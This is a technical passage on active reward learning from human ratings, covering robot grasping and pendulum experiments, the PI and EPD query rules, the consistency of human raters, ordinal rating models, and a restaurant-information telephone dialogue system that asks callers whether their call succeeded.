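The hand had five fingers and 15 joints and was mounted on an arm with seven joints. The policy chose the positions of the 15 hand joints. The robot had no camera and no information about the object or where the fingers touched it. The program calculated the force at each fingertip from the joint torques and the geometry of the hand, and the sizes of these forces were the only features in the outcome. The object was a cardboard box of 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 cm containing 350 g of metal bars, which kept the robot from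 lifting it with a very unstable grip or by crushing it.

Daniel and colleagues ran three trials, each with ten iterations of 15 rollouts. The expert gave ratings between −1,000 and 1,000. The program used probability of improvement (PI) to pick candidate grasps, and it asked the expert to rate one only if σ was more than three times the expert's noise (λ = 3). This threshold was stricter than those that had worked well on the arm.

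After the experiment, the researchers measured progress by giving the grasps separate grades, which the program never used. A grasp scored −1 if the hand failed to lift the box or dropped it at a slight push, 0 if the grip was stable but the box had turned, and 1 if the grip was stable and the box had kept its orientation.

The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials. It asked for 6 ratings in the first, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, which is 4%, 8% and 18% of the 150 rollouts.

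For comparison, Daniel and colleagues trained the robot with a simple hand-written reward for reaching a certain total finger force. By the end of training, the robot lifted the box reliably in two trials and in 10 of the last 15 grasps of the third, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The expert could give a turned box a lower rating, and the learned reward could presumably reflect this even without orientation as a feature, because a turned box loads the fingers differently. However, the Gaussian process received each fingertip force separately, while the hand-written rule used only their sum. Daniel and colleagues call the rule naive, and a more careful one might have done better. As in the arm experiment, they did not test a learner that asked about randomly chosen grasps, so the low number of ratings cannot be credited to PI.

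### Why a broken thumb led to more questions

In the third trial the grasps improved quickly at first. After 80 rollouts they got worse, because the outermost joint of the thumb had failed and the robot could no longer reproduce its good grasps. It had to find a different grip, and the number of questions to the expert rose sharply.

Daniel and colleagues attribute the rise to the variance. The new grips produced fingertip forces unlike any the expert had rated, so σ was large and the program requested new ratings. The failed grasps did not themselves raise σ. If a fingertip had worn smooth and let the box slip at the usual forces, σ would have stayed small and the program would not have requested more ratings.

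The variance explains why the new grasps passed the threshold, but they also needed the highest PI to be nominated. Suppose the best-rated grasp has a posterior mean of 800 and a σ of 50, and an unfamiliar grasp has a mean of 0 and a σ of 500. With a margin ξ near zero, PI is about 50% for the old grasp and 5% for the unfamiliar one. The program would nominate the old grasp, which the expert had already rated, and end the round without a question. The unfamiliar grasp would be nominated only if ξ exceeded about 90 points or the pool left out the old grasps. The description of the grasping trials gives neither the margin nor the pool. A pool limited to the latest 15 rollouts, as in the later arm experiments, would explain the rise well. Each poor rating would reduce that grasp's PI to almost nothing, and the next nominee would be another unrated grasp.

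### Reusing the ratings for a pestle

Because the reward model used only fingertip forces, Daniel and colleagues could try it on another object, a wooden pestle 18 cm long and between 3 and 4.5 cm thick. They gave the Gaussian process the ratings from the first trial with the box, and the robot could not ask for more ratings. It had to find new joint positions that produced similar forces, and it learned to grasp the pestle reliably.

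This trial shows that six ratings for one object can be enough to learn to grasp another, at least when similar forces make a good grasp on both. One success in one trial doesn't establish how often this works, since it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate above 5%. There was also no run on the pestle with the hand-written reward, which had been good enough to lift the box. The trial doesn't test the method for choosing queries either, since it involved no queries to the expert.

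### How consistently people rate the same behaviour

Daniel and colleagues say in their 2015 paper that they were the human experts in all their experiments, and they leave tests with non-experts to future work. This is common in the field. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from human preferences, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. Someone who designed the features and the rating scale probably rates more consistently than a stranger would.

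Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how consistently 90 crowdworkers rated identical clips. The workers watched 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then watched the same 100 again without being told they were repeats. Half the workers rated each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

The workers who gave numbers repeated their rating exactly for 25.2% of the clips, came within one point for 58.2%, and came within two points for 77.7%. The workers with only two options repeated their answer for 76.3%.

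These figures do not fit the single Gaussian error that the reward model assumes. The rate of exact repeats implies noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With that noise, 67% of the repeated ratings should have been within one point and 89% within two. Large discrepancies were more common than this, perhaps because some workers were much less consistent than others.

Noise of this size would also have mattered for the robot hand. The agreement within one point implies a noise of about 1.3 points, or 260 on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000. With λ = 3, σ would have to exceed 780 before the program asked for a rating. Even before any ratings, σ would normally be that large only if most true rewards were near one end of the scale or the other. The setting therefore seems to depend on a very consistent expert.

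Many workers also changed their standard between the two halves. Of the 45 who gave numbers, 41 changed their average rating by more than half a point, 25 of them upwards, and the change in ratings was statistically significant for 27 of the 45. Independent errors would mostly cancel over 100 clips, so these shifts suggest that ratings in the same session share errors. Seven ratings of one outcome bring σ just below half a point when the noise is 1.3 points, but they don't remove a shared shift of half a point from the prediction.

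Drift is a particular problem when the rater watches an agent learn. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, suggest that people first reward an agent for trying things out and later expect it to pursue the goal. They examined ratings from 50 people in three simulated games and found that clips that looked alike often had very different ratings. This was clearer in the two games that required exploration than in the third, a bowling game. It is weaker evidence of drift than different ratings of the same clip would be, since two clips can look alike to an image-recognition model and still differ in something the rater noticed. To limit the effect of drift, Ji and Chen compare ratings only within windows of ten consecutive clips, about five seconds, and count differences below 5% of the rating range as ties.

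One could instead model the rater's changing standard by adding a slowly changing offset b(t) to the Gaussian process, so that R = f(o) + b(t) + η. But the agent improves over the same period, so if the ratings stay level, the behaviour may have stayed the same, or it may have improved while the rater became stricter. Showing some old rollouts again would separate the two cases. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also recommends repeating questions to estimate a rater's variance. The 2014 algorithm never queries the same rollout twice, so it has to estimate β from ratings of different outcomes.

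### Treating ratings as an order

Treating ratings as numbers also assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in quality. Yu and colleagues point out that a rater may see a larger difference between 5 and 7 than between 3 and 5. Newer methods partly avoid this problem by asking raters to choose a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". They use neural networks as reward models instead of Gaussian processes.

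White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide the method that later papers use as their baseline. The network predicts the total reward of a short piece of behaviour, and the program rescales this to a value r between 0 and 1. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 divide the range into n classes, which the program numbers from 0. The probability that the rater chooses class i is proportional to

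exp( −k (r − Bᵢ)(r − Bᵢ₊₁) )

where k controls how sharply the classes are separated. The program sets the boundaries so that each class contains as many pieces of behaviour as the rater put there, which allows for strict and lenient raters. Training then makes the rater's actual choices as probable as possible.

This method pushes all the behaviour in a class towards the same value, which encourages the model to ignore differences between two "good" attempts. The r² terms cancel when the program normalises the probabilities, so the top class becomes more probable all the way up to r = 1, and the bottom class all the way down to r = 0. White and colleagues' statement that a class is most probable at its midpoint is therefore wrong for these two classes.

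The training method also treats the classes as unrelated labels, so it does not directly use the fact that 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and adds a second training goal, in which the network predicts a number computed from the class with a logarithmic formula. The method learns how much weight to give each goal. In tests on six simulated control tasks, with two to six classes, 2,000 ratings per setting and ten runs, it consistently earned more reward than the baseline. But a program generated all the ratings from the true reward, so the results provide little evidence about how the method handles inconsistent human ratings. The learned weights express uncertainty, but each is a single number for the whole data set, as β is, and cannot indicate which rollout the expert should rate next.

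R4, a method from Kharyal and colleagues, uses only the order of the classes. It draws one trajectory from each class, predicts each trajectory's total reward and ranks the trajectories by those predictions. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and class. If three trajectories belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation to ranking so that the network can be trained on this loss. It needs no class boundaries, and two trajectories in the same class can have quite different predicted rewards.

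They tested R4 with eight people, who rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a one-legged robot hopping forward (Hopper), or both. Participants rated 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and the program used a random 100 of each person's ratings. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12, and could skip clips or extend the scale. For each person, the program trained five reward models and then a separate policy on each. The table shows the policies' true reward, with standard deviations.

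| Task | Raters | R4 | Baseline of White and colleagues | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.0047 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.0055 |

R4 was clearly better on both tasks, and it did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the first three were not given the survey. The group was small and unusually expert. Seven of the eight named computing, artificial intelligence or machine learning as their field, and all had received guidance on what counted as good behaviour.

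Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign of preferences that the true reward does not capture, but it could also reflect inconsistent rating. Their analysis of noisy labels shows that R4 does not need the noise to be constant or unbiased. R4 fits the average rating, so it ranks behaviour correctly as long as better behaviour receives a higher rating on average. This condition can fail during live training if a rater becomes stricter faster than the agent improves. The user study avoided this problem by drawing its clips at random from finished training runs.

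The study did not test the choice of questions either. In separate simulations with live feedback, R4 selected behaviour for feedback partly by its high predicted reward and without regard to uncertainty, while three of the four competing methods selected the behaviour their models were most uncertain about. On four of the six tasks, R4 reached significantly higher final rewards than all its competitors. But the methods also learned from the feedback differently, so this result is not evidence against asking about uncertain cases.

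### What an ordinal label does to the mean and the variance

White and colleagues obtain a substitute for σ by training several networks and asking about the behaviour on which their predictions vary most. A Gaussian process can keep a proper σ if it uses an ordinal noise model, as in *POLAR* (2022), a framework for learning robot behaviour from human feedback. The true reward f(o) remains a continuous quantity, thresholds b₀ < b₁ < … divide it into classes, and the probability of label r is

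P(r) = g( (b_r − f(o)) / c ) − g( (b_{r−1} − f(o)) / c )

Here c is the noise in the labels, and g is an S-shaped function such as the normal cumulative distribution Φ. The posterior mean now depends only on the thresholds and the order of the classes, not on the numbers assigned to the classes. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. Fixed thresholds do not correct for drift, however, because a rater who becomes stricter has in effect moved them.

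The posterior is no longer Gaussian, so a program has to approximate its mean and variance. The variance also depends on the answer, unlike with numerical ratings. Suppose the true reward has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the thresholds separating "bad", "neutral" and "good" are −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the remaining σ for a single outcome.

| Answer | σ after one answer | σ after the same answer twice |
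|---|---|---|
| Any numerical rating | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| "Neutral" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "Good" | 0.58 | 0.54 |

A rating of "neutral" sets both an upper and a lower limit, but "good" sets only a lower one, so it remains unclear how good the attempt was. A second "good" has about an 81% chance of occurring and adds little, lowering σ only from 1.8 to 1.7 times the noise. This undermines the threshold test of the 2014 algorithm, which relies on one rating to bring σ below the noise. With λ = 1.5, the test would permit repeated questions about the same attempt, and only the separate ban on repeats would prevent them.

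More classes would make each answer more informative, but only if people can use them consistently. *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (2021) used a Gaussian process with a real walking robot and offered only "very bad", "neutral" and "very good" because ordinal labels were likely to be noisy. In White and colleagues' simulations, more classes helped on a two-legged walking task and hurt on a four-legged one. During live training, R4 starts with several classes for poor attempts, merges them as the agent improves, and adds a new class when an attempt falls outside the existing range. A new top class gives "good" an upper limit, which reduces the uncertainty about the attempts the policy is most likely to imitate.

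## A pendulum swing-up: asking only when the rating would change the policy

A rating is useful to the agent only if it could change what the agent does next. Probability of improvement (PI) and the other rules that Daniel and colleagues tried in 2014 score a rollout without reference to the policy, so they cannot account for this. In 2015, Daniel and colleagues introduced expected policy divergence (EPD), which accounts for a rating's effect on the policy, and tested it on the simulated arm and on a pendulum that has to swing upright.

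*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the same idea with a learner that already knows one action is worse than another in some situation. The learner can choose correctly without finding out how much worse the action is, although a learner that wanted an accurate reward model would have reason to keep asking.

### Two policy updates, with and without the rating

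Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, a master's thesis that uses EPD to teach movements to a simulated arm, sets out the computation step by step:

1. The program updates the policy using the present reward model. The result, π̃, is the baseline for every candidate.
2. For one candidate rollout, the program assumes a rating R, as if the expert had given it, and recalculates the predicted rewards of all the rollouts in the batch.
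3. The program updates the original policy again, this time using the recalculated rewards. The result is π\*.
4. The program measures how much π\* differs from π̃.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with another hypothetical rating and averages the differences. This average is the candidate's EPD.

The expert sees the candidate with the highest EPD if that EPD reaches a threshold κ set by the designer. Both updates start from the same policy and use the same rollouts, so only the hypothetical rating can make their results differ. Comparing π\* with the current policy would also include the change that the next update will make anyway.

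The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π\* ‖ π̃) = ∫ π\*(ω) log( π\*(ω) / π̃(ω) ) dω

Here ω denotes the controller settings. The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between each setting's probability under π\* and its probability under π̃, over settings drawn from π\*. It is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. For two one-parameter Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart, it equals d²/2, so a threshold of κ = 0.02 corresponds to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

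With more than about 20 parameters, the calculation can become numerically unstable. Daniel and colleagues then compare the weights that the policy update gives to the individual rollouts. If γ̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of rollout i without the hypothetical rating and γᵢ\* its weight with it, the divergence is approximately

Σᵢ γᵢ\* log( γᵢ\* / γ̃ᵢ )

This version treats every rollout as distinct. If a rating shifts weight between two rollouts with almost the same controller settings, the sum increases even though the fitted policy hardly changes.

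### How one rating changes the other predictions

Step 2 depends on how far a rating of outcome o changes the predicted reward of another outcome o′. Let c(o′, o) be the covariance between the two rewards that remains after the ratings so far:

c(o′, o) = k(o′, o) − **k**(o′)ᵀ K⁻¹ **k**(o)

This is the formula for the posterior variance with two different outcomes in it, and c(o, o) is σ²(o). Before the expert answers, the new rating R has mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o) + β. Its covariance with the reward f(o′) is c(o′, o), because the rating error is independent of the reward. The standard rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another then gives the new mean:

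μ_new(o′) = μ(o′) + [ c(o′, o) / (σ²(o) + β) ] × ( R − μ(o) )

The last factor is the surprise, the difference between the rating and the prediction. The fraction in front determines how much of the surprise carries over to o′, and the program can compute this fraction without knowing R.

If the rating equals the prediction, the surprise is zero and no predicted reward changes. The rating would still reduce the variance, but the policy update uses only the means, so π\* would be identical to π̃. A program that assumed the most likely rating for every candidate would therefore calculate an EPD of zero for each one and never request a rating.

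Daniel and colleagues instead use two hypothetical ratings, μ(o) + σ(o) and μ(o) − σ(o). In the 2015 paper, σ² includes the rating noise β. If σ² is the posterior variance alone, the two ratings are μ(o) ± √(σ²(o) + β). Given equal weight, they have the same mean and variance as the full distribution of possible ratings. They come from the unscented transform, which uses a few chosen points to estimate how a nonlinear calculation changes a distribution. For small policy changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the surprise, so two points give nearly the right average, but for large changes the result is only an approximation.

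With these ratings, the predicted reward of o′ changes by

± c(o′, o) / √(σ²(o) + β)

If the model is already certain about the candidate, σ(o) and the covariance are both zero, and the rating changes nothing. Even when σ(o) is large, the rating changes the policy only if the candidate's reward is correlated with the rewards of rollouts that affect the policy, and the rating changes those rewards by different amounts. Raising them all equally would leave their weights the same.

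The earlier example with two ratings shows how this rule differs from the maximum-variance rule. Suppose the latest batch has two rollouts with outcomes 0.5 and 2, and an earlier batch contained a rollout with outcome 5. The policy gives each rollout in the latest batch a weight proportional to exp(μ(o)/η), with the temperature η fixed at 0.5. In the table, the upper sign is for a rating above the prediction and the lower sign is for a rating below it.

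| Rollout to ask about | σ(o) | Change in μ(0.5) | Change in μ(2) | EPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | ±0.20 | ∓0.14 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.78 | ∓0.07 | ±0.73 | 0.24 |
| 5 (earlier batch) | 1.00 | 0.00 | ±0.01 | 0.00006 |

The maximum-variance rule would select outcome 5 for rating, while EPD selects outcome 2. Outcome 5 is so far from the current behaviour that its rating would give almost no information about the two rollouts that matter. If the latest batch also contained a rollout with outcome 5, the EPD of outcome 5 would rise to 0.25, and that of outcome 2 would be slightly lower, at 0.23. The model's uncertainty about outcome 5 would not have increased, but a good rating would now give the policy a rollout to imitate.

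EPD can therefore also miss good behaviour. If outcome 5 was excellent and the policy abandoned it because of a prediction near the prior mean of zero, EPD gives no reason to go back and check.

### A large change need not be an improvement

EPD measures how far the policy would move, but not how much reward that would gain. Suppose two rollouts have equal predicted rewards, and one rating would change the difference between them by 0.02 in either direction. With a temperature of 0.01, the KL divergence is 0.33, higher than for any question in the table, although the better rollout would earn only 0.02 more reward.

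The policy-search method REPS can make such cases common, because it usually sets the temperature so that the policy moves as far as the designer allows. If all the differences between predicted rewards in a batch shrink tenfold, so does the temperature, and the policy moves just as far but gains only a tenth as much predicted reward.

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) also object that changing the policy the most is a different goal from finding the best policy. EPD did worse than their own rule in gridworlds.

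### The noise correction and the cost

Daniel and colleagues also describe a correction for the expert's inconsistency. It subtracts the noise's standard deviation, √β, from the distance between each hypothetical rating and the prediction. In the example, this reduces the distance from 0.84 to 0.53 for outcome 2 and from 0.43 to 0.12 for outcome 0.5. The EPD falls from 0.24 to 0.11 for outcome 2 and from 0.054 to 0.004 for outcome 0.5. At κ = 0.02, outcome 0.5 would no longer justify a question.

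The correction counts the noise twice. The formula for the new mean already gives a noisy rating less weight by dividing by σ²(o) + β, and real ratings do scatter by the full √(σ²(o) + β). Subtracting √β makes the program ask less often, especially about outcomes whose reward is already fairly certain. That may save questions, but raising κ would do so more transparently.

The main drawback is computing time, because each candidate requires two hypothetical changes to the reward model and two policy updates. For a batch of ten rollouts, the program performs 21 policy updates, including the baseline, before it can choose one question. For a pool of all 500 past rollouts, it performs 1,001, and it has to start again after each answer. Changing the reward model takes little computation because the formula above gives the new means directly. With REPS, the policy updates are also manageable,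 since each one only reweights rollouts the robot has already made.

EPD is harder to use when a policy update requires a long training run. Lindner and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" for large sets of possible questions, and they left it out of their experiments with simulated walking and swimming robots.

Daniel and colleagues also tested two variants that halve the computation by using only one hypothetical rating, either the optimistic μ + σ or the pessimistic μ − σ. They call these UCB and LCB, for upper and lower confidence bound, but this UCB differs from the acquisition rule of the same name.

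In their comparison on the five-link arm, the two-point and pessimistic versions needed the fewest questions, and the optimistic version needed more for the same reward. The exponential weights may explain this. When the latest batch in the example includes outcome 5, the optimistic rating gives a KL divergence of 0.41 and the pessimistic one only 0.09, because the optimistic rating gives that rollout the largest weight in the policy, while the pessimistic rating reduces a weight that was already small. At the same threshold, the optimistic version would therefore ask more questions.

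Another curve in the same plot, labelled "random sampling", shows a variant that drew ten hypothetical ratings at random from the predicted distribution for each candidate and averaged the resulting KL divergences. The label refers to how these ratings were drawn; the program still asked about the candidate with the highest average. This variant also worked well, but it took about five times as much computation as using two chosen ratings.

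### EPD and PI on the five-link arm

For the main comparison on the arm, Daniel and colleagues set κ to 0.02 for EPD and λ to 1.1 for PI so that both rules would earn similar rewards. λ is the uncertainty, relative to the rating noise, required to ask a question. The program could ask only about the latest batch, and it stopped asking when the trajectory it nominated already had a rating.

The rewards were indeed similar, and EPD used fewer queries. It made more of them early on and stopped after about 400 rollouts, when the policy had converged. PI kept querying until the plot ends at around 900 rollouts, although the policy was no longer improving. Even after the policy has settled, a new rollout can have a good chance of beating the best-rated one, and PI does not take into account whether a rating would change the policy.

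Removing both restrictions almost doubled the number of questions for PI but barely changed it for EPD. This supports the paper's claim that EPD can do without the restrictions. Even without them, EPD gives low scores to rollouts that no longer resemble the current policy's and, in most cases, to rollouts the expert has already rated.

However, EPD also earned more reward without the restrictions, as PI did. The improvement took almost no extra questions, which suggests that some rollouts from earlier batches were worth asking about. An earlier rollout can still be worth rating after the policy has changed if its outcome resembles current ones. PI reached its best reward earlier than EPD in this comparison, so at least some of its additional questions were probably useful.

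### Swinging up the pendulum

The pendulum is a pole that hangs from a motorised joint. According to Daniel and colleagues, the motor is too weak to lift the pole directly, so the robot has to build momentum by swinging it one way before swinging it upright the other way.

In simulation, the pole was 0.5 m long and weighed 10 kg, and the joint could exert up to 30 N·m. These figures do not quite fit the description of a task that requires a preliminary swing. If the mass is spread evenly along the pole, as the paper states, gravity exerts at most about 25 N·m, so the motor could lift the pole slowly without one. The swing would be necessary if all the mass were at the tip, because gravity would then exert up to 49 N·m.

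The outcome was a single number, computed from the angle θ of the joint at each of 250 time steps:

φ₁ = −Σₜ ( 1 − cos(θₜ + π) )

Each step contributes 0 when the pole is upright and −2 when it hangs straight down. The programmed expert returned the same number with random noise added.

The robot made ten rollouts per round. Because it can swing the pole up clockwise or anticlockwise, Daniel and colleagues used a hierarchical version of REPS that can keep several solutions at once. They started with 100 sub-policies, set κ to 0.001 and left λ at 1.1.

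EPD earned slightly more reward than PI while asking less than half as many questions. The final rewards varied considerably between runs because some solutions swung past the upright position before returning to it.

This task was a very easy test of reward learning. The true reward equaled the only feature, so the Gaussian process just had to learn a straight line. A few ratings spread over the range of outcomes would probably have been enough, however the program chose them. The result is therefore stronger evidence that PI leads to unnecessary questions than that EPD selects especially informative ones.

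The real pendulum's pole was 1 m long and also weighed 10 kg, and a person gave the ratings. Daniel and colleagues added a second feature, the sum of the pole's kinetic and potential energy over the rollout. Early in training, this feature helps distinguish a robot that swings back first from one that only tries to push the pole straight up. A programmer would find it hard to specify the right amount of energy, but a person can give the more promising attempts a better rating.

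With κ = 0.005, the robot learned the swing-up in all three trials, after an average of about eight questions. The plots cover 150 rollouts, so the expert rated roughly one in twenty. In the third trial, the robot learned to swing back twice before bringing the pole upright. These trials show that EPD works on a physical robot with a human rater, but not that it needs fewer questions there than PI, which Daniel and colleagues did not run on the real pendulum.

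### How fair the thresholds make the comparison

Comparing the number of questions two rules ask makes sense only when they reach similar rewards, since any rule can ask fewer questions by learning less. Choosing λ and κ to match the rewards is therefore reasonable, but it does not show which rule is more efficient. Several values of λ may lead to the same reward with different numbers of questions, and a fair comparison would use the value that needs the fewest.

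PI probably asked more questions than it needed at λ = 1.1, because in the earlier threshold test on the arm, λ = 1.3 gave a similar reward with fewer questions. PI might therefore have matched EPD's reward with fewer questions than the main comparison suggests. On the simulated pendulum, EPD achieved a higher reward with fewer questions, so it was clearly better than PI at λ = 1.1. But Daniel and colleagues had changed κ by a factor of 20 for the new task and left λ unchanged. A stricter λ might have removed many of PI's questions with little loss of reward. Plotting reward against the number of questions for a range of both thresholds would show whether EPD is better throughout.

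λ is also easier to set than κ. It compares the model's uncertainty with the expert's noise, so a value has a similar meaning on different tasks. The meaning of a κ value depends on the policy and on the method for updating it. For a policy with one parameter, the κ values of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.005 correspond to shifts of 0.2, 0.04 and 0.1 standard deviations, and the theory doesn't specify which shift is worth an expert's time. On the simulated tasks, the designer can try several values and check them against the true reward. With a human expert, trying each new value uses up ratings, which the method is supposed to save.

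EPD decides both which rollout to ask about and when to stop asking. On the arm, part of its advantage came from stopping after about 400 rollouts while PI continued. Daniel and colleagues did not test a learner that chose rollouts at random but stopped when no candidate's EPD reached κ, which would share that advantage. If such a learner did as well as EPD with as few questions, the saving would come almost entirely from the stopping rule.

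## A telephone dialogue system that asks callers only when it is unsure

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) adapts active reward learning to a telephone system that gives information about restaurants in Cambridge, England. The raters are the callers themselves. While a robot can repeat an old movement whenever the program needs a rating for it, a caller can rate only the conversation that has just ended, and may hang up before doing so.

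The database holds about 150 restaurants. Callers search it by food, area and price range, and can then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. At each turn, the policy chooses one of 20 types of action, such as asking for a price range. A conversation of N turns earns 20 − N points if it succeeds and −N if it fails, so the policy learns to succeed in few turns.

It is hard to tell whether a conversation succeeded. Researchers who pay callers can set each one a task and check whether the system supplied everything the task required. Real callers have their own goals, so there is no set task to check against. Even paid callers' ratings often disagree with the check. In one example, a caller who had to get a restaurant's phone number and address forgot about the address and rated the call a success. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) adds that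 paid callers worry about losing their payment and that real ones may be too polite to report a failure.

In the trials, paid callers answered one question: "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The rating was therefore either success or failure.

### From a conversation to 64 numbers

A Gaussian process needs inputs of a fixed length, but conversations have different numbers of turns. Daniel and colleagues chose their robots' features by hand, but Su and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to compress each conversation into 64 numbers. This kind of network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward.

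The program first describes every turn with 74 numbers. According to Su and colleagues' 2018 article, 21 of them encode the most likely type of request or statement the caller made, 38 summarise the system's estimates about the conversation, 14 encode the system's reply, and one gives the turn number as a fraction of the 30-turn limit.

One half of the network reads the turns forwards and the other half reads them backwards. Each half produces 32 numbers per turn, which together form a vector **h**ₜ of 64 numbers. The description of the whole conversation is the average over its T turns:

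**d** = (1/T) Σₜ **h**ₜ

To make this average informative, the researchers added a second network that reconstructs the original turns from **d** alone. They trained both networks on 8,565 recorded conversations to minimise the squared reconstruction error. This training needs no success ratings, so all the ratings can be used for the reward model.

However, the features that help to reconstruct a conversation do not necessarily determine its success. When Su and colleagues plotted 650 test conversations, length was one of the most prominent features. Most failed conversations longer than 15 turns lay close together, but other failures were scattered among the successes.

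The 74 numbers also leave out which value the system believes the caller wants for each search criterion, and record only how uncertain it is. So if the speech recogniser misrecognises the type of food with high confidence and the caller does not object, the conversation may look much like a success.

The researchers also tried a description from a network trained on labelled, simulated calls to predict success. The policy learned slightly faster with it, but after 300 conversations the two descriptions worked about equally well.

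### How Gaussian-process classification works

For success-or-failure ratings, Gaussian-process classification puts the Gaussian process on a hidden quantity, the latent function f(**d**), which can take any value. A formula known as the probit link converts it into the probability of a success rating:

P(success) = Φ( f(**d**) )

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A latent value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a value of 1 gives 0.84, and a value of −2 gives 0.02. It is as if the caller added a standard normal error to f and reported a success if the sum was positive. This is the ordinal noise model with two classes.

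Each rating multiplies the Gaussian by a factor Φ, so the posterior needs an approximation, as with other ordinal labels. Su and colleagues use expectation propagation, which *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) describes as highly accurate and computationally efficient for this kind of model.

The method approximates each rating's factor Φ with a Gaussian. The program replaces one of these Gaussians with the exact factor and calculates the mean and variance of the result. It then adjusts that Gaussian until the overall approximation has the same mean and variance, as *Predictive Approaches For Gaussian Process Classifier Model Selection* (2012) explains. The program repeats this for each rating, usually over several passes, until the Gaussians stop changing.

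For example, suppose f has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a caller rates one conversation a success. The mean rises to 0.56 and the variance falls to 0.68. For another conversation with the same description, the approximation gives a success probability of 0.668, compared with the exact value of 2/3.

With this prior, Φ(f) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If s of n ratings of identical conversations are successes, the exact probability of success is therefore (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

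### When the system asks

At the end of a call, the program computes the posterior mean μ and variance σ² of f(**d**). It then averages over its uncertainty about f to get the success probability:

Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

The 1 is the variance of the caller's random error, and σ² adds the model's own uncertainty. If the result lies between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks for a rating. It uses the answer to update the reward model and to decide whether the conversation earns the 20 points. Otherwise, it bases that decision on the reward model's prediction.

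The upper limit, 0.85, is the probability threshold, and the lower limit is 1 minus that. Su and colleagues call the threshold λ, but it is unrelated to Daniel and colleagues' λ, which is used to compare σ with the rating noise.

The table gives three cases. Its last column shows the variance that would remain after another rating of the same conversation.

| μ | σ² | Success probability | Question? | σ² after another rating |
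|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.91 | No | 0.19 after "success", 0.17 after "failure" |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.77 | Yes | 2.0 after "success", 1.3 after "failure" |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.048 after either answer |

The model predicts success in both cases with a mean of 1.5, but when σ² = 3 the prediction is too uncertain for the system to skip the rating. At this mean, the system asks for a rating whenever σ² exceeds about 1.1.

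In the third case, the model's estimate of f is already quite precise, and one more rating would barely change it. The system still asks, because callers are equally likely to report success or failure. Under the rule of succession, 50 successes and 50 failures leave the estimated probability of success at 0.5, so the system would ask for a 101st rating. A maximum-variance rule would have selected something else to ask about long before then.

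The question is still somewhat useful because the answer also sets the reward for that conversation. The final reward is either 0 or 20, and a prediction of 0.5 favours neither. But these questions do little to improve the reward model.

The rule of succession gives a probability of 0.83 after four successes in four identical conversations, so the system asks again. After a fifth success the probability is 0.86, and the system stops asking. The number of successes needed depends on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were above about 2.9 instead of 1, a single success would be enough.

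Su and colleagues also add a white-noise term with variance σₙ² to the kernel to allow for inconsistent ratings. Their printed formula adds it for every pair of conversations, which would shift all latent values together if taken literally. White noise should be added only when a conversation is paired with itself. *EigenGP* (2012) notes that such noise has the same effect in a probit model as a larger link variance, so the success probability becomes Φ(μ/√(1 + σ² + σₙ²)).

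The noise term therefore also affects when the system asks for a rating, as Su and colleagues point out in their conference slides. If σₙ² is 1, the success probability in the first row of the table drops from 0.91 to 0.84, so the system asks after all.

Su's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2018), describes how the researchers chose the threshold by trying 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 with simulated callers. The policy learned best at 0.85, with only slightly more questions than at the lower values. In the trials with people, they started the threshold at 1, which means asking after every call, and lowered it to 0.85 over the first 50 conversations.

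### Deciding on arrival or choosing from a pool

In the robot experiments, the program chose among stored rollouts, which is called pool-based active learning. The telephone system uses stream-based active learning, in which the program decides whether to ask about each conversation as it arrives. Su gives the practical reason that it is more natural to ask callers about their own conversation than about someone else's earlier one.

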